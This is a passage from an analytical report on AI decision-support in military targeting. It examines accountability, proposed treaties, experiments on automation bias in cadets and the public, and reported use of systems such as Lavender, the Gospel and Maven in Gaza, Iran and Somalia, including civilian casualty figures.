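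Congress has used defense authorization acts to monitor part of this policy. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The act for fiscal 2025 requires regular reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. The Pentagon could meet both requirements without telling Congress that a headquarters had halved the time its officers spend checking Maven's recommendations.

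### Who has to know what

No one person can know everything that matters about a classification, so people have to divide the work, and each has to pass on what the others need.

| Role | What this person must know | Who else needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What each label means, and which data trained the model | Testers, legal advisers |
| Tester | How often the system errs in each set of conditions, and which conditions nobody has tested | Commanders, operators |
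| Legal adviser | Whom and what the force may attack, and whether the label matches that definition | Developers, commanders |
| Commander | What the attack is for, how much certainty it needs and how long staff have to check | The whole staff |
| Operator | What the current entry is based on, and what the sensors can't see | The commander |

Suppose a developer trains software to label trucks "logistics vehicle" if they deliver anything to an armed group, including food. A tester finds that the label is right 95% of the time. A legal adviser approves attacks on trucks that carry the group's ammunition. The operator reports a logistics vehicle, the commander assumes it is carrying ammunition, and the strike kills a grocer delivering food. All five may have done their jobs competently, but nobody compared the developer's definition with what the legal adviser had approved.

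Investigators would start with the commander. Corn says they would ask whether the commander reasonably relied on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. If the label's definition was in a manual the legal adviser had, the force had a feasible check and didn't use it. If the vendor kept the definition secret, the commander had little basis for relying on the label.

Criminal responsibility is harder to establish. A war crime generally requires intent or recklessness, and five people who each lacked one fact may have had neither. Military superiors can be liable for subordinates' crimes that they should have known about and failed to prevent, but software is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. The developer probably did not plan or decide on the attack.

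Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, the state is still responsible for everything its armed forces do, regardless of what each officer knew, and may have to pay compensation for violations. But if every decision was reasonable on the information available, there may have been no violation, and the state may owe the grocer's family nothing under this rule.

After Minab, each group could hold another responsible. A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself." Palantir had denied responsibility for the underlying data, and some Central Command staff had expected the software to flag old intelligence. A force can reduce this problem by naming one officer who must compare the definitions, the test conditions and the age of the data before anyone uses a system, so that investigators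 know whose decision to examine if the comparison is skipped.

### Would new binding rules help?

Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that international law already applies fully to weapons with AI, that such weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" sets no standard beyond existing humanitarian law.

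Existing law does have an advantage, because the duty to verify targets, written in 1977, names no technology and so covers satellites, drones and language models. A treaty that described today's systems in detail could be out of date before enough states had ratified it. Precise limits can also do harm in cases their drafters didn't foresee. If a rule required a person to approve every shot, an air defense crew might fail to stop a missile aimed at a city.

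Austria argues that leaving the details to each state will produce many national interpretations and weaken the law. The ICRC therefore proposes specific limits, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would also restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily. An autonomous weapon sent to destroy the bus might reach it after the soldiers have left and the usual passengers have returned. The restriction would have a military disadvantage, because a force would need a human-controlled weapon even to attack a bus carrying troops on an otherwise empty road.

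The case for specific limits is stronger on verification, because existing law can apply to every attack and still be too vague for anyone to check compliance. An inspector could confirm whether a weapon was set to shut down after an hour, but could hardly tell whether its crew had exercised an "appropriate" level of judgment.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would leave most decision support unregulated. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states adopt safeguards. If "the basis" means the only basis, the moratorium would mostly stop the rubber-stamping that the ICRC already considers incompatible with the law. If it means any part of the basis, the moratorium might also stop staff from using a detector that spots children near a target. The ICRC thinks well-designed decision support may reduce civilian harm,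 and it has not called for a moratorium in its submission.

Governments could regulate decision support without waiting for a treaty. A defense ministry could order legal reviews of all software that nominates targets, require a record of what a person examined before each approval, and limit how many targets one officer may approve in a shift. But a later minister could cancel the order, just as Hegseth cut the Pentagon's civilian harm teams.

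## Do people correct a machine that is wrong?

Leaving the final decision to a person protects civilians only if that person notices when the software is wrong. People can accept a wrong output that they could have checked, which is called automation bias, or reject a correct output because a machine produced it, which is called algorithm aversion. An experiment has to measure both errors, because a person can avoid either one completely by always rejecting or always accepting the output.

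Automation bias can lead to an error of commission, in which the user follows a wrong recommendation, or an error of omission, in which the user fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Some Central Command staff may have made an error of omission before the Minab strike, when they expected Maven to flag old intelligence. The experiments on targeting tasks mostly test errors of commission.

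### Friend or enemy, with a second opinion

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), had 9,000 participants in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and some of the features were hidden.

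After most answers, an adviser gave its own identification, and participants could keep or change theirs. On screen, the researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. They decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the one still in training.

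Participants changed their answers in 23% of the cases where they received advice. With only two possible answers, random advice contradicts the first answer about half the time. If participants rarely changed an answer that the adviser had agreed with, they changed their answer in about 46% of disagreements.

People who were better at the task changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly did so 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had identified none. With other factors held constant, people with a middling background in AI changed their answers most often, 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because people who know a little about AI overestimate both their own understanding and what AI can do.

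Half the advice was right, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that led to the right answer rose with their background in AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%. Those with more background seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, which matters more than how often they followed it.

### West Point cadets and the public

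In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with the 702 people in the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The rows on AI advice cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
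|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after advice, according to the summary tables | 23% | 14% |
| Changed answer, according to the text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

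Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong AI advice. They followed it 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The figures of 9.0% and 3.9% understate the problem because they appear to include cases in which the AI was right and this error was impossible. The cadets made only 20 such errors, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.4% to 12.1%.

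The algorithm aversion figures of 45.1% and 44.4% need even more care. Kahn and colleagues counted a case as aversion if the AI was right and the participant did not switch to its answer. But the totals suggest that they included participants who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. In the easier rounds, the cadets received AI advice 516 times, and it was right in roughly 258 of those cases. The study counted 229 cases as aversion, which would be about 89% of the times the AI was right. Since cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft without help, most of the 229 probably involved no disagreement with the AI.

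Kahn and colleagues conclude that people rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, and that cadets were no better than the public in this respect. The data don't clearly support either conclusion. To measure aversion to AI advice, the researchers would need to count only cases in which the participant was wrong and the AI was right, and compare them with cases in which a human analyst gave the same advice.

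The paper's tables also show that cadets changed 14% of their answers after advice, while its text gives 6.5%, an unexplained difference. The tables leave out cases in which no advice arrived and participants had no chance to change their answers, but including those cases would lower the 14% only to about 12%. The comparison between the groups is less affected, since cadets changed their answers roughly 60% as often as the public in both the tables and the text.

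Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI (6.5%) or a human (6.1%) made almost no difference to cadets. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' attention to testing as a sign that their trust was well calibrated. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but the claim about testing in this experiment was uninformative, and cadets had no way to find that out. A vendor's untrue claim might influence them in the same way.

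### A robot that guessed

People deferred to the machine much more often in a simulated drone task where its advice was random. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each one as enemy or civilian. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol. Participants identified the missing symbol from memory, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions included a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

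The robot told participants that it could make mistakes. It disagreed with them at random in half of the 12 rounds.

| Result | University sample (135 people) | Online sample (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed their answer when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision on firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

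The fall in accuracy applies only to rounds in which the robot disagreed. People almost always kept their answers when it agreed, so if their accuracy in those rounds stayed near 72%, the university sample's accuracy over all 12 rounds was about 63%. Random advice would then have lowered their accuracy by about nine percentage points, which is still a large drop.

Participants had little chance in 12 rounds to detect that the robot was answering at random, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might have been expected to disregard a robot that disagreed with them half the time. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have agreed with a person who was right 72% of the time in about eight of the 12 rounds, and the random robot agreed in six. Participants never learned which answers were correct, so they couldn't tell whether the disagreements came from a poor adviser or a run of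 their own mistakes.

Participants' main mistake was misjudging the robot. They were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and the online sample rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If it had been better, changing an uncertain answer would have been reasonable. Participants who kept their answers when the robot disagreed had started out more confident than those who changed them (66% versus 49% in the university sample), but even they became less confident after the disagreement.

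The robot's appearance mattered little. In the university sample, having the robot in the room rather than on a screen made no detectable difference. Online, people reversed 67.9% of their answers when a humanlike robot that talked disagreed with them, and 65.1% when the disagreement came from a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box. Making a military interface look less human would therefore probably do little to prevent overtrust.

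### Labels that made no difference

An experiment funded by the Australian Army found no measurable effect of AI labels on decisions to shoot. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested trainee officers in 2024 and reported the results in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and controlled the sight of a remote weapon with a mouse. They were ordered to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission and to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent.

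The clips showed a person coming out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, or walking past with a gun or a phone. The screen showed a correct AI label, an incorrect one or none. After finding no effect among 54 trainees who watched clear footage, the researchers suspected the objects had been too easy to see, so they blurred the clips and tested another 27.

| Share of decisions that were correct | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
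|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| No label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect label | 75.9% | 72.2% |

In blurred footage, the trainees did slightly better with incorrect labels than with correct ones, almost certainly by chance. If the clips were evenly divided, each figure for blurred footage is based on 108 decisions, and the difference between correct and incorrect labels is three decisions. A sample that small could easily miss an effect of ten percentage points, so the experiment does not show that labels are harmless in poor visibility.

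Trainees could usually see when a label was wrong. Many said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake, even though later labels were sometimes right. This distrust protected them from bad labels but also deprived them of help they needed. According to the researchers' statistical model, a trainee who saw a person in military clothing with a rifle made the right decision about 94% of the time in clear footage. When the person held a camera instead, the figure fell to 32%, so about two-thirds of trainees would have shot them. The camera had an unusual shape, and correct labels did not measurably reduce the error.

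Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that participants hesitated to shoot. They report that in clear footage trainees were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% when they should have fired. These figures are hard to reconcile with the result for the camera. They make more sense if they mean that 96.1% of decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of decisions to shoot were right. If so, nearly a third of the shots were at people holding a camera or a phone. Most trainees remained confident even in their wrong decisions.

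### When people don't want a machine's advice

*Black Box Warfare*, the Israeli study with the replica targeting system, found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion," especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Its participants did a task closer to a targeting cell's work than identifying aircraft from three features. The abstract doesn't give the size of the effect.

An officer who refuses a machine's recommendation to strike because 20 civilians might die may be applying the proportionality rule correctly. The refusal shows aversion to the machine only if the officer would have approved the same strike, on the same evidence, had a human analyst recommended it. Even then, the officer may have had good reason to trust the analyst more. To show that rejecting the machine's recommendation was a mistake, a researcher must establish that the recommendation was right, which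 is difficult when the disagreement is about how many civilian deaths are acceptable.

People also seem to object to moral advice from a machine in particular. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in military settings, compared advice from a robot with advice from a human. One participant wrote of the robot, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." Another thought it "useful for intel" but did not much trust its advice. No participant wrote that they had followed the robot blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons. But people may not know what influenced them, so their explanations are weaker evidence than a comparison of their decisions with and without the advice.

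Kahn and colleagues illustrate the danger of aversion with the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

If the system displayed the word "civilian" and the crew overruled it, they rejected a correct machine classification, though fear of an attack could explain their decision better than distrust of machines. If it displayed correct data, such as the aircraft's altitude, and left the crew to identify the aircraft, they may have misread the evidence without rejecting any classification.

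People made the opposite error with the Patriot air defense system in 2003. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents that killed three people after failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The units' established practice was to rely on the automated settings. Simply training crews to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would not solve both problems, because more deference to the machine might have saved the passengers on Flight 655 and less might have prevented the Patriot deaths.

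### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the experiments is probably whether participants could check the advice.

| Experiment | What participants could check | Time to decide | How they could learn of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn; Kahn and colleagues | The aircraft's visible features | 10 or 7 seconds for the first answer | Feedback in practice rounds only |
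| Holbrook and colleagues | Only their memory of a brief image | No limit after the images | They couldn't |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | The person and the object on the screen | About 20 seconds | By comparing the label with the footage |

People deferred most when they had only a doubtful memory to rely on, and least when they could watch the person themselves. An officer looking at clear video of a tank is in a similar position to the Australian trainees. An officer given a rating, calculated from phone records, that a man is 80% likely to belong to an armed group is more like someone in the drone task, because the officer can't see membership in the records and may never learn whether the rating was right. People could therefore defer most often to the kinds of output that are hardest to correct.

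Time pressure might make people defer to the machine because they can't look for themselves, or it might make them fall back on their first impression. These experiments can't distinguish the two effects, because none varied only the time limit while giving similar people the same task. In the nine-country study, participants changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds could also hide more of the aircraft. Several Australian trainees found their clips too slow to feel urgent, which may have made the labels easier to ignore.

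The stakes may affect which kind of advice people accept. In both of Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than to change "enemy" to "civilian". This fits the reluctance that *Black Box Warfare* found when a strike threatened many civilians. In a simulation, however, nobody dies if a participant holds fire. A commander who thinks sparing a target will get his own troops killed may feel the opposite pressure.

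Experiments also tend to use machines that are wrong far more often than a force would tolerate. The aircraft adviser and the drone robot were no more accurate than chance. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a system is wrong once in 50 cases, an operator may see 49 good recommendations before the bad one and have little reason to check it closely. The experiments could therefore underestimate how often people would miss rare errors.

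The number of recommendations also affects how many errors get through. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, distinguishes between two effects of decision support, which influences how people respond and also increases the scale and speed of attacks on lawful targets. These effects can combine. Suppose 5% of a system's recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch nine errors out of ten. With 40 recommendations a day, one error gets through about every five days. With 1,000 a day, five get through every day, even if the reviewers are just as careful.

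### Does training help?

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they will probably use such systems as officers. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this training and experience help explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), goes further than the experiment supports, because the researchers did not test any training. They compared people who had chosen a military career and been admitted to West Point with people who had not.

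The groups differed in other ways too. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT's release made chatbots familiar to many people, and the cadets took it in 2025. Fifty-nine percent of the cadets were studying science or engineering, compared with 36% of the public. The cadets were also much better at recognizing the aircraft before they received any advice.

The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, trust in AI and knowledge of AI. In the same analysis, knowing more about AI did not measurably reduce the chance of following wrong advice, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to lessons about AI in particular. General military training, greater motivation or selection could explain it just as well.

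Horowitz told Defense One that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective," and that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now." To find out whether such training works, an academy could assign half a class at random to a course on machine errors and test everyone a few months later. The test would need to include both correct and incorrect machine advice, because if the trained group rejected more of both, the course might only have taught them to distrust the machine.

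Changing when people see the AI's recommendation might help, but it is unlikely to be enough. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to think before they see the recommendation, or showing it only if they ask. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. Talbert similarly proposes hiding a confidence score until an analyst has recorded a judgment. But participants in the drone task recorded their own answers before the robot spoke, and they still reversed most of the answers it disagreed with. Recording an answer first gives people something to compare with the machine's, but they also need evidence that can settle the disagreement.

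Experiments on individuals also miss errors that come from the organization. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing orders might require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who obeys such an order may have no automation bias. Researchers could test this by giving whole teams different procedures and measuring how many wrong recommendations each team stops. In one procedure, a superior would expect forty approvals by the end of the shift.

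### Questions without an answer key

Most of these experiments test recognition, such as whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, or whether a person is holding a rifle or a camera. Researchers know the correct answers, so they can count mistakes. None of the experiments with known answers had participants judge whether a driver who delivers food to an armed group is a lawful target, or whether six civilian deaths are excessive for the destruction of a depot. The cadets' low rate of following wrong advice about wing shapes therefore does not show how they would respond to wrong advice about the law.

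Researchers could test decisions about legal status if they chose cases on which lawyers agree. They could give officers a file on a school that soldiers had used as a barracks, with an AI recommendation to attack it and a report that the soldiers left yesterday. An officer who approved the attack would be making an error of commission. In a harder version, researchers would leave out the report and record whether the officer asks if the soldiers are still there. This would also test for errors of omission, which the aircraft experiments could not measure.

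*Black Box Warfare* comes closer to proportionality because its scenarios include collateral damage, but scoring accuracy would require agreement on which strikes were excessive, and the experts in Statman and colleagues' experiment did not agree. Researchers could still measure how much a recommendation changes people's decisions, for example by showing some officers a forecast of six deaths and others the same forecast labelled "proportionate". If more officers in the second group approve the strike, the label has changed their decision although it added no information about the target, the civilians or the military advantage.

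## What does the use of these systems in war show?

Researchers know which recommendations are wrong when they test targeting software with volunteers, but they seldom know this in war. The evidence from war therefore consists of testimony from officers, statements by armed forces and companies, and outside counts of strikes and deaths. Much of it concerns Israel's war in Gaza and US operations in Iran and Somalia.

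### Gaza: the Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

Three Israeli programs have drawn the most attention. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) mainly proposes buildings and other structures as targets, Lavender rates people, and "Where's Daddy?" tracks people until they go home.

The Gospel sends its recommendations to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said staff had previously found about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that in the war of May 2021 the new system produced 100 a day and Israel attacked half of them, which implies about 550 targets attacked over the war's 11 days. But according to NPR, only about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel struck came from the Gospel. Kohavi may have been counting the output of the whole targeting division, which employs hundreds of people.

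The Gospel's share of the targets after October 2023 is even less clear. In early November the military said the division had identified more than 12,000 targets. By mid-December the military was striking as many as 250 a day, and NPR could not tell how many of those the software had proposed.

In a review of the 2021 war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the system's data was flawed because analysts had discarded the intelligence on anything they judged not to be a target. A program trained on such data gets many examples of weapons stores but few of the ordinary warehouses that analysts examined and ruled out. The institute's vice president hoped the military had since corrected this.

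The main account of Lavender appeared in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, which had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. The Guardian also received the testimony and published its own report. According to +972, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The cutoff varied. When officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program also flagged police and civil defense workers. At one point it listed as many as 37,000 men.

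The Israeli military called some of the claims baseless and said others misunderstood its orders and international law.

| Subject | The officers' account, in +972 and The Guardian | The Israeli military's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that marks people as likely members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad | A database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives to attack |
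| How staff chose people | They relied heavily on its list | The military uses no AI system to identify operatives or predict who is one |
| Review | One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target | Analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition and the military's own rules |
| Attacks on homes | "Where's Daddy?" tracked men until they were home, where attacking them was easier | Forces attack only military targets and operatives |

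The officers said the military approved wide use of Lavender after checking a sample of its list and finding it 90% accurate. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of 37,000 men did not belong on the list. The accuracy figure depends on the cutoff and on the definition of an operative, and both reportedly changed. A check that counted a Hamas policeman as a correct result would not show that he was a lawful target.

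Even if the 90% accuracy figure were correct, it would be a poor guide to civilian deaths. Suppose a force attacks 1,000 listed men at home, 900 of them operatives, and each strike kills the man and four relatives. The strikes would kill 900 operatives and 4,100 other people. Errors in the list would account for 500 of the 4,100, made up of the 100 men wrongly listed and their 400 relatives. The other 3,600 would be relatives of real operatives, killed because the force chose to attack the men at home. Two of the officers said the military typically attacked junior militants with unguided bombs, which destroyed whole houses.

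The officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each target told The Guardian that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." At that speed, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. Another officer defended the practice, arguing that in wartime a junior militant is not worth the staff time needed for a careful check, so the software's margin of error is acceptable.

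The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The military mostly describes what its orders require, and the officers describe what they say some people did. An order to examine every target independently does not prevent a tired analyst from approving dozens a day at a glance. The military also says its AI tools are used at the intelligence-gathering stage, and that other staff, including legal advisers, review a target afterward. If so, the 20-second check may have been one of several. But The Guardian's sources said that before October 7, staff discussed each person and a legal adviser signed off, and that this process sped up dramatically afterward.

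Later reporting supports parts of the officers' account. The New York Times investigation also found looser limits on civilian harm and weaker methods of estimating it. In 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz obtained internal documents about Server in the Sky, software aboard Israel's Hermes drones that detects and classifies targets during flight. The software also determines whether to send its findings to headquarters or troops, so it can filter the evidence before any analyst sees it. These documents concern a different system from Lavender and do not establish how accurate Lavender was or how long a typical review took.

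### How Maven turns a detection into a target

The US military has said more about the scale of its system than Israel has. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described it to a House subcommittee in May 2026. According to Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, analysts used to watch drone video for sixteen hours a day and carry what they found between PowerPoint slides and eight unconnected screens. Maven Smart System puts the work on one platform. In outline, a detection moves through it as follows:

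1. Computer vision searches the video and images and alerts an analyst to an object.
2. The analyst examines the object alongside other intelligence, such as intercepted signals.
3. If staff propose it as a target, colleagues elsewhere work on the same entry through shared workflows.
4. Someone with the authority to do so approves or rejects the attack.

Stanley counts more than 50,000 users, from troops in the field to the president, with hundreds working in the system at once. He does not say who must approve a target at each stage or what that person must review before approving it. Sharing an entry prevents retyping errors, but it can also spread a mistaken label to everyone at once. If five people read the same entry, it may look as though all five checked it.

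The best-known measure of Maven's efficiency is Probasco's finding that about 20 people could match the output of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. If each group produced 100 targets in an eight-hour shift, the older cell would have had 160 hours of staff time for each target and the newer one 1.6 hours. The older cell probably spent some of the extra hours copying coordinates from one screen to another, work that can be cut without harm. It may have spent others having a second analyst take a fresh look at the image. The comparison measures output, so it can't show how much of each kind of work the force gave up.

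### Iran: 1,000 targets in 24 hours

Stanley credits Maven and a companion data platform with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran within weeks and with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds." In the same statement, he says the time needed to synchronize targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. "Seconds" therefore probably refers to a single step, such as passing a finished target to the next person, rather than the whole process.

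*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. "Supported" could mean that software found the target, or only that an officer viewed it on Maven's map. In March the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, a status meant to secure its long-term funding.

Claude's role is also unclear. An essay in War on the Rocks states that Maven, running Claude, helped generate and prioritize targets. Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces attacked more than 3,000 targets using intelligence gathered by Claude. That description could cover both targets Claude proposed and targets for which it only summarized a report. The Journal had earlier reported that the military used Claude in the raid that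 captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*.

A widely cited figure for the war is 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, an average of one about every 86 seconds. War on the Rocks concludes that this leaves about 86 seconds per targeting decision, but that would be true only if one officer made all the decisions on the day of the strikes.

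Many of the targets had been identified long before the attack. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a list of fixed targets that the United States compiled over decades and that military lawyers could examine. Former officials told Albergotti that people would also have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack.

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 targets came from such a list, and 45 officers reviewed 20 each over two ten-hour days. Each target would get an hour of review. If the other 100 turned up during the day of the strikes and ten officers were always on duty to review them, each of those targets could get 2.4 hours, even with a strike landing every 86 seconds on average.

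The actual reviews could also have been much shorter than 86 seconds. A commander who signs off 300 prepared targets in half an hour spends six seconds on each. Whether that is reckless depends on what work others did on the targets beforehand and whether the commander can tell which ones they doubted. The 20-second figure reported from Gaza comes from one officer, but it is stronger evidence about review time because he was describing how he worked.

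The pace still matters because people need time to review the targets. Reviewing 1,000 targets for an hour each takes 125 eight-hour shifts, and preparing targets early leaves more time for the facts to change, as they had at the school in Minab. To judge the reviews, an investigator would need to know how many qualified people took part, when they did the work and what they examined.

### Somalia before and after Maven

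Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces in Somalia, in December 2017. Its models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, used Airwars' records to compare alleged US strikes in the two years on either side of that date. The Intercept and Airwars jointly published the analysis on November 18, 2026. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, gives the analysis's main figures, from which the deaths per strike are calculated.

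| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The greater number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19. The rates in the last row correspond to about 9 harmful strikes out of 64 in the earlier period and at least 31 out of 153 in the later one. With numbers this small, the difference between those rates could easily be due to chance.

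Other things changed too. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities," which lifted Obama-era rules, including the near-certainty standard. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) adds that approval moved from the White House to lower levels of command. The November analysis acknowledges these changes and mentions the growing use of private contractors.

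The comparison is harder to interpret because the looser rules came about nine months before Maven. The "before" period therefore combines roughly 15 months under the strict rules with nine under the loose ones, while the "after" period falls entirely under the loose ones. Comparing only those nine months with the period after Maven arrived would be fairer, though it would leave fewer strikes to study. Iraq and Syria can't serve as a comparison group without Maven, because Shabibi reports that it arrived there in the same month.

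Political decisions can also increase strikes without new software. Oladipo counts 144 US strikes in Somalia in the first year of Trump's second term, more than half the total for his entire first term. The US had already been using Maven there for years, so its introduction doesn't explain the increase.

The death counts also depend on the criteria for inclusion. Broad criteria can attribute other forces' strikes to the United States, while narrow ones can miss covert American strikes, according to an article carried by Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived summary, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from declared or likely US actions, counting only reports that Airwars rated "fair" or that US forces confirmed. US forces had confirmed five deaths. The November analysis has a minimum of 104 for just four of those years, so it presumably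 uses wider criteria or newer findings.

The analysis supports only the conclusion that civilian deaths did not fall after Maven arrived. Maven may have contributed to the rise in deaths by helping US forces find more people to attack, which was one of its purposes. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample.

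### The claim that AI reduces harm

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war." Stanley claims that AI can search large datasets faster, "and often more accurately, than any analyst alone." Neither his statement nor the parts of Palantir's reply that Bot Mutiny quotes include error rates or figures on civilian harm.

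Albergotti thinks AI would be unlikely to repeat the analysts' mistakes at Minab because it can take in far more material. He says reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have asked for computer vision to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did. If the software runs only after a person becomes suspicious, it can't catch errors that no one has noticed.

Minab is a good reason to run such comparisons on every fixed target, but a single case chosen because people failed can't show whether AI reduces harm overall. A force could test the idea on old target files by mixing sites that later proved to be civilian with sites that were military, then counting how many of each the program flagged. False alarms matter because people would soon ignore a program that flagged half the list.

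An essay in War on the Rocks suggests using AI as a "live red team" that keeps challenging each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This could help a commander who has little time, if the challenges draw on evidence that the targeting software didn't use. However, the essay reports no trial of this, and its author concedes that examining a machine's reasoning may use up the time that the machine saved.

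A senior Israeli military source made a similar claim about estimating harm, telling The Guardian that an algorithm calculates how many civilians remain in a building and displays green, yellow or red. He called the measurement "very accurate." Richard Moyes, who heads the campaign group Article 36, replied by pointing to the widespread flattening of an urban area. Both statements could be true, since a force can count the people in a building correctly and still set a high limit on how many it may kill.

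Supporters and critics may also be measuring different things. Suppose better software halves civilian deaths per strike, from 0.4 to 0.2, but makes targets so much easier to find that a force carries out 300 strikes instead of 100. Total civilian deaths then rise from 40 to 60. Whether the software reduced harm depends partly on whether the force would have carried out the other 200 strikes without it.

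### What Congress heard in September

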